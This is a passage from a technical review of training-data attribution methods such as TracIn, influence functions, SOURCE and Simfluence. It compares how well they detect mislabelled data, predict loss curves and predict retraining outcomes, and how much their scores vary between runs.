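Deng and colleagues also derived an estimate of the error that needs no retraining. Let $\dot w_t$ be the predicted change in the weights at step $t$ after an example's removal. The error that the step adds to coordinate $i$ is of the order of

$$\eta_t\left(\frac{\lVert \dot w_t\rVert^2}{\sqrt{\hat v_{t,i}}} + \frac{[H_t\dot w_t]_i^2}{\hat v_{t,i}}\right)$$

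Both terms are large for weights with a small second moment, where Adam magnifies small differences. The second term comes from Adam's denominator and does not arise under SGD. In four tests, the estimate summed over the run had a Spearman correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true error across 4,992 examples. The estimate could help identify which scores to distrust, though the tests cover only small MNIST networks.

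Since errors build up over time, forecasting only a short way ahead may select better data than forecasting over the whole run. Deng and colleagues tested this by scoring a random set of candidates at every training step and training on the best ones. The score is the predicted amount by which each candidate would lower the validation loss $K$ steps later. With $K = 0$, it is close to a single TracIn term, except that it uses Adam's update. The alternative is to score all the data after one complete run and retrain on the best part.

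The best horizon for the fully connected network on MNIST was 5 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-2}$, 10 steps at $10^{-3}$ and 25 steps at $10^{-4}$. Longer horizons capture more of an example's effect, but the error outweighs the gain sooner at high learning rates. In all four test settings, selection during training with a short horizon matched or beat selection after a complete run, and AdamW-influence beat SGD-influence. Deng and colleagues expect scoring a complete run to stay competitive at low learning rates and in short runs.

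### What this implies for TracIn

The 0.480 for GPT-2 in Deng's table is the score of the baseline, SGD-influence, which is the unrolled method. The table does not include TracIn, but TracIn also treats the raw gradient as the update, which is the assumption that caused the gap. If it were used to predict the effect of removing training data from an AdamW run, TracIn would have this error in addition to the error from leaving out the product of later steps.

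Deng and colleagues tested TracIn on data selection. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2-1B on instructions and measured its perplexity (how badly it predicts a text, so lower is better) on a question-answering task. Under full fine-tuning on half of the data, perplexity was 2.152 for data chosen by TracIn after a complete run, 2.029 for SGD-influence during training, 1.957 for AdamW-influence after a complete run, and 1.886 for AdamW-influence during training. TracIn did worst in all eight comparisons, though sometimes by less than the variation between runs. Each of the other methods differs from TracIn in more than the optimizer, so the results don't show how much of the gap Adam's rescaling would close. They also don't show whether TracIn's choices helped at all, because there was no comparison with randomly selected data.

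In the same work's MNIST experiments, assuming the wrong optimizer accounted for a larger share of SGD-influence's error when the learning rate was low and few steps remained, because the first-order error was then small. Each TracIn term covers only one step, so rescaling should remove a large part of the error in each term in an AdamW run. The one-step correlations of 0.84 and 0.99 also suggest this.

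## Tests against mislabelled data, loss curves and retraining

One-step tests measure how well a gradient dot product estimates the effect of a single update. People use TracIn for larger tasks, such as cleaning a dataset or explaining a prediction, and researchers have tested complete scores by searching for wrong labels, predicting the loss curves of new training runs, and retraining models on part of the data. The search for wrong labels uses only each example's score on itself, while the other two tests depend on sums of scores between different examples.

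### Searching for wrong labels

Pruthi and colleagues first trained a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels. To make the mislabelled set described earlier, they relabelled a tenth of the 50,000 training images with the incorrect class to which the model gave the highest probability, then trained again. These labels imitate human mistakes better than random ones would. They reduced test accuracy from 93.4% to 87.0%.

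They ranked all the images by self-influence, using nine checkpoints and the last layer's gradients, and assumed that a person would then check the list from the top. In random order, the first 20% of the list would contain 20% of the wrong labels. With TracInCP, it contained more than 80%, or over 4,000 of the 5,000 wrong labels among the first 10,000 images. The figure was below 50% for influence functions and for representer points, a method that explains a prediction as a weighted sum of last-layer similarities to the training examples. Correcting the wrong labels that each method found raised test accuracy most with TracInCP.

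The MNIST model was small enough to compute self-influence from all the weights at every training step. Summing over every step found wrong labels a little faster than summing over a few checkpoints, so using only the checkpoints loses little for this purpose. Both methods beat influence functions and representer points.

The arithmetic of the last layer explains why the ranking works. The gradient there is the outer product of an error signal $e$ and an input $a$, so an example's self-influence is

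$$\text{TracInCP}(z, z) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\, \lVert g_{t_i} \rVert^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\, \lVert e_{t_i} \rVert^2\, \lVert a_{t_i} \rVert^2$$

With the usual classification loss, $e$ lists the predicted probability of each class, with 1 subtracted for the labelled class. Suppose a cat-or-dog classifier gives a photograph of a cat a probability of 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog". If the label is "cat", the error signal is (−0.1, 0.1) and its squared length is 0.02. If the label is "dog", the error signal is (0.9, −0.9) and its squared length is 1.62, 81 times larger. The ranking therefore mostly reflects how low a probability the model gave each example's label at the checkpoints.

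TracInCP may lead on CIFAR-10 because it uses checkpoints from before the model had memorized the wrong labels, as well as later ones. The two rival methods use only the final model, which had fitted nearly all of those labels. If that is the reason, ranking examples by average loss over the same checkpoints, which needs no gradients, might do about as well. Pruthi and colleagues did not include such a ranking, though they note that people can detect wrong labels without any notion of influence.

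Later results are weaker. In their work on weighting parameters, Li and colleagues mislabelled 10% of a set of 50,000 ImageNet images and computed self-influence at the final checkpoint only. The area under the ROC curve was 54.4% for a ResNet-18 and 71.3% for a vision transformer, compared with 50% for guessing. This measure is the probability that a randomly chosen mislabelled image ranks above a randomly chosen correctly labelled one. The CIFAR-10 result corresponds to at least 83% if the share of wrong labels falls steadily down the list. The data and networks differ, but the gap fits the view that the earlier checkpoints matter.

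In a much harder test, reported in *On Training Data Influence of GPT Models*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2024) flipped 40% of the labels in a set of film-review sentences and trained a language model with 410 million weights to classify them. The model reached 53% accuracy. Ranking by TracInCP found only slightly more wrong labels than checking in random order, probably because self-influence detects wrong labels as exceptions to what a model has learned, and this one had barely learned the task. Their own method, GPTfluence, found slightly fewer wrong labels than TracInCP, but correcting labels in its order improved test accuracy more, so the labels that are easiest to detect may not be the ones that harm accuracy most.

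### What self-influence leaves untested

A self-influence score depends on the length of a gradient but not its direction. Two training examples with gradients (3, 4) and (4, −3) both have a self-influence of 25 at a learning rate of 1, but their scores for a test example with gradient (3, 4) are 25 and 0. If a faulty program reversed the signs of half the training gradients, every self-influence score would stay the same, and the program would find the same wrong labels. But half of its scores for test examples would have the wrong sign. A good result on mislabelled data therefore supports TracIn as a detector of unusual examples, but is almost no evidence that its lists of proponents and opponents are correct. Bae and colleagues likewise write that the connection between such tasks and the effects of retraining is often unclear.

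K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, proposed a test that does compare different examples. They took 1,000 MNIST training images of zeros and ones, added a small mark to 100 of the zeros, and relabelled those as ones. A model trained on this set learns to classify any marked zero as a one. The test examples were 100 other zeros with the same mark, and a good method should score the marked training images above the clean ones. They averaged the scores over 20 models.

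On the digits, all the methods passed. On a similar set of handwritten letters, only TracIn-Ideal, TracInCP and the cosine similarity of gradients at the final checkpoint passed, while influence functions, representer points and Grad-Dot failed. This is evidence that TracIn's scores between different examples are informative, but the test was easy because a tenth of the training images carried an identical mark and nothing else could explain the label. The results for single models also varied a lot.

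### Predicting the loss curves of new runs

If the scores describe what each example does to the test loss, they should predict how that loss develops when a model trains on other examples in another order. Guu, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *Simfluence*, built this test. It starts from the test example's actual loss before training and subtracts a fixed credit for each example in each batch:

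$$\hat\ell_{t+1}(z') = \hat\ell_t(z') - \sum_{z \in B_t} c(z, z')$$

The credit $c(z, z')$ can be computed with TracInCP, by averaging the learning rate times the gradient dot product over the checkpoints. It can also be fitted to the changes in test loss recorded in earlier runs. With a batch size of one, the fitted credit is the average drop in test loss per visit to $z$, which is TracIn-Ideal divided by the number of visits. Guu and colleagues call the fitted version the additive simulator.

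They fine-tuned T0, a 3-billion-parameter language model, changing only a small number of its parameters. Each run trained on 64 examples, drawn from a pool of 100, for four epochs in batches of four. They used 20 runs to set the credits, two to tune the fitting, and ten others to test. In COPA, the model has to choose the more plausible continuation of a sentence, and in RTE it has to determine whether one statement follows from another.

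| Task | Source of the credits | Squared error over all steps | Rank correlation at the final step |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | TracInCP, 10 checkpoints | 5.873 | 0.448 |
| | TracInCP, all steps | 5.792 | 0.469 |
| | Observed losses (TracIn-Ideal) | 2.506 | 0.786 |
| | Observed losses, with a multiplying factor | 1.503 | 0.886 |
| RTE | TracInCP, 10 checkpoints | 3.317 | 0.040 |
| | TracInCP, all steps | 3.733 | 0.034 |
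| | Observed losses (TracIn-Ideal) | 3.096 | 0.543 |
| | Observed losses, with a multiplying factor | 0.819 | 0.887 |

The third column is the mean squared difference between predicted and actual loss, so lower is better. The last column is the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual final losses across the test examples. It measures how well the predictions identify test examples with high final loss, not how well they rank training examples.

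Using every step of all 20 runs instead of ten checkpoints changed the results very little, and made them slightly worse on RTE. Both versions average the same kind of quantity, and ten checkpoints already sampled it well enough. Each term estimates how a plain gradient step on one example would change the test loss, but the real steps used Adam-type optimizers and batches of four examples. More checkpoints reduce the sampling error but don't correct this mismatch. An observed change in loss already includes the effects of the optimizer, the curvature and the rest of the batch.

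Guu and colleagues noticed that TracInCP's loss curves often had a reasonable shape but the wrong size, which they attribute to the optimizer. They therefore multiplied each curve by the factor that best fitted the true losses. TracInCP still did worse, even with this advantage that no real user would have, so the scale of its predictions is not the main problem.

They attribute the whole gap between TracInCP and the additive simulator to estimating losses instead of observing them. But the additive simulator may also benefit from learning its credits, including how to divide a batch's effect among its examples, from the same kind of data it is tested on. TracInCP learns only the scale from earlier runs. On RTE, moreover, the simulator's advantage is clear only in the rank correlation, because its squared error varied between runs by 3.161, about as much as its average of 3.096.

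The last row for each task shows a limit of TracIn-Ideal itself, which is that perfectly accounting for past runs doesn't guarantee good forecasts for runs with other data. Suppose two redundant examples each halve the test loss. Starting from 100, the first visit lowers the loss by 50 and the second by 25, whichever example comes first. A fixed credit per example can't reproduce this, but a rule that multiplies the current loss by a learned factor can. The best simulator combines such a factor with a fixed credit. When Guu and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights instead of a few, the purely additive version reached rank correlations between 0.12 and 0.45 in five combinations of model and task, and the combined version reached 0.38 to 0.81.

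Chai and colleagues repeated the comparison on Pythia language models and five tasks. For models with 410 million, 1 billion and 2.8 billion weights, TracInCP's average rank correlation was 0.42, 0.45 and 0.71, against 0.78, 0.74 and 0.88 for Simfluence. Correlations on individual tasks ranged from −0.20 on RTE to 0.997 on translation. On the smallest model, TracInCP had a lower squared error than Simfluence (0.41 with all steps, against 0.77), so the ranking of the methods depends on the measure.

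In all 15 combinations of model and task, TracIn gave the same rank correlation, to three decimal places, with ten checkpoints as with all steps. Grad-Dot's correlations were also close to these in most cases. This may be because the test examples' starting losses differ by more than the predicted changes, so the final ranking hardly depends on the scores. If so, a high correlation on this measure, such as the one for translation, is weak evidence for TracIn.

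### Retraining on random subsets

Attribution researchers most often test predictions about retraining with the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the measure that Ilyas and Engstrom used for MAGIC. For a test example $z'$ and any method that gives scores $\tau(z, z')$, the full procedure is as follows:

1. Draw $M$ random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_M$ of the training data, usually half of it each.
2. Train new models on each subset, with different random seeds, and average their outputs on $z'$ to get $\bar f_j(z')$.
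3. For each subset, add up the scores of the examples in it.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation $\rho$ between the two lists, and average it over many test examples.

$$\text{LDS}(z') = \rho\Big(\big\{\bar f_j(z')\big\}_{j=1}^{M},\ \Big\{\sum_{z \in S_j} \tau(z, z')\Big\}_{j=1}^{M}\Big)$$

When the linear datamodeling score (LDS) uses the loss as the model output, TracIn scores need a minus sign, because a positive TracIn score means that a training example lowered the loss. Random attribution scores give an LDS of about 0. Even a perfect method usually scores below 1 when the retrained models use different seeds, because random variation between training runs also affects their outputs. Bae and colleagues found that LDS rose when they averaged more models per subset, so LDS figures from different papers are comparable only if the retraining was done in a comparable way. They used 100 subsets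 with 5 to 100 models each, which required training 500 to 10,000 models per task.

The LDS measures how well attribution scores predict the effect of leaving out training examples, not how well TracIn divides up the drop in loss. Each random half also leaves out so many examples that the result depends more on scores across the whole training set than on those of the ten strongest proponents.

Bae and colleagues ran it to evaluate SOURCE, their approximation of unrolling. Their tasks were two regression problems; image classification on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10; three text classification tasks with BERT; and language modelling with GPT-2. TracIn and SOURCE both used six checkpoints. The other methods used only the final checkpoint. They were influence functions, similarity of the model's internal representations, and TRAK, which compresses gradients and corrects for the correlations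 between them.

When scores came from a single trained model, SOURCE had the highest LDS throughout, and influence functions did better than TracIn. These models had trained close to convergence, which suits influence functions. The text models trained with AdamW, but the TracIn formula in the comparison used raw gradients, so TracIn's scores on those tasks also had error from ignoring the optimizer.

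The methods ranked differently when training was short. Bae and colleagues replaced 30% of the target values in one regression dataset with random numbers, gave 30% of the FashionMNIST images new labels, and trained for only three epochs to avoid overfitting. TracIn and SOURCE used the checkpoint from the end of each epoch. On both tasks, TracIn beat influence functions, and SOURCE beat both. Not assuming convergence therefore helps with partly trained models, though a method that also accounts for later training steps benefits more.

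To test the top of each method's ranking, Bae and colleagues took 100 correctly classified test examples, removed each one's strongest proponents from the training set, and retrained. With a better ranking, the same number of removals should flip more predictions. Removing SOURCE's proponents flipped more predictions than removing those of TracIn or the other methods.

### TracIn in later benchmarks

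Li and colleagues trained image classifiers on 50,000 ImageNet images and a GPT-2 model from scratch on WikiText-103, a collection of encyclopedia text. They computed the LDS from 100 random halves of each training set. Their TracIn results use only the last checkpoint, so the table here lists them as Grad-Dot. EK-FAC is an influence-function method that efficiently approximates the Hessian.

| Model | Grad-Dot | Grad-Dot with layer weights | TRAK | EK-FAC |
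|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.17 | not tested |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.15 | not tested |
| GPT-2, WikiText-103 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

The third column shows results with the paper's proposed method, which multiplies each layer's part of the dot product by a learned weight. The weights are chosen so that the top-ranked training examples stand out from the rest, and the method needs no retrained models. On the ResNet, it doubled Grad-Dot's LDS, raising it above that of plain TRAK. Much of Grad-Dot's weakness there evidently comes from counting all layers equally. Layer weighting could also be applied to each term of a checkpoint sum, though this was not tested.

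For models that generate images, Grad-Dot's LDS ranged from 0.01 to 0.18 on four datasets. The best of the specialized methods reached 0.13 to 0.34 on the same data.

A 2026 benchmark that Quirke and colleagues ran with their library Bergson reports no results for TracIn or Grad-Dot, but it gives a rough idea of how well other methods work on language models. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on WikiText, retrained it 400 times and scored 50 test passages. The LDS was 0.98 for MAGIC, 0.39 for SOURCE, 0.26 for EK-FAC, and 0.18 for TrackStar, an influence-function method that compresses its gradients. Bergson can compute Grad-Dot, which it treats as an influence function without the Hessian, but it cannot sum Grad-Dot over several checkpoints. Of the retraining benchmarks above, only the one for SOURCE tested such a sum.

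### How much the scores change between runs

All these tests assume a stable answer to compare with. K and Søgaard tested this assumption on small sets of handwritten digits and letters. They trained the same small network several times, changing only the starting weights, only the order of the data or only the batch size. For each test example, they compared the scores of all the training examples between pairs of runs. They did the same with real leave-one-out effects, measured by retraining without each example from the same starting weights. The table gives the Spearman correlations for the digits.

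| Score | New starting weights | New data order | New batch size | New weights and order | The same, averaged over 20 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| TracIn-Ideal | 0.69 | 0.43 | not defined | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| TracInCP | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Leave-one-out effects from two runs barely agreed, and K and Søgaard conclude that leave-one-out cannot serve as a gold standard for judging other methods. Their data may not support so strong a conclusion, because telling zeros from ones is easy and the network reached 95–100% accuracy. With about 1,000 similar images, removing one hardly changes the test loss, so the ranking of these tiny effects is mostly noise. But Bae and colleagues saw the same problem on larger tasks. When they retrained models without one example instead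 of without half the data, the LDS of every method dropped sharply. This is the main reason for testing with large subsets.

The order of the data affected TracIn-Ideal far more than TracInCP, as their definitions imply. But high agreement between runs does not make a score correct. Representer point scores agreed between runs at least as well as TracInCP scores did on the digits, but they failed to find the marked training images among the letters.

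K and Søgaard's remedy is to average each score over many models with different starting weights and data orders. The last column of the table compares the averages from two separate groups of 20 models. For TracInCP, the overlap between the top tenths of the two rankings rose from 62% to 82%, where chance would give 10%. For TracIn-Ideal, the overlap on the digits stayed at about 20%, even though its overall correlation improved. The averaged leave-one-out effects still barely agreed, with a correlation of −0.01 on the letters.

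Averaging scores over several models can also make predictions more accurate. When Bae and colleagues averaged over ten models, the LDS rose considerably, particularly for TRAK, influence functions and SOURCE. The target of an LDS test with several seeds is an average over runs, and a score from one run contains details that the average does not.

Averaging TracInCP scores over ten models takes ten times the training, storage and gradient computation. The averaged score describes an example's usual effect under a given training recipe, which helps when choosing data for future models. Explaining why one deployed model made a particular mistake requires the scores from that model's own run.
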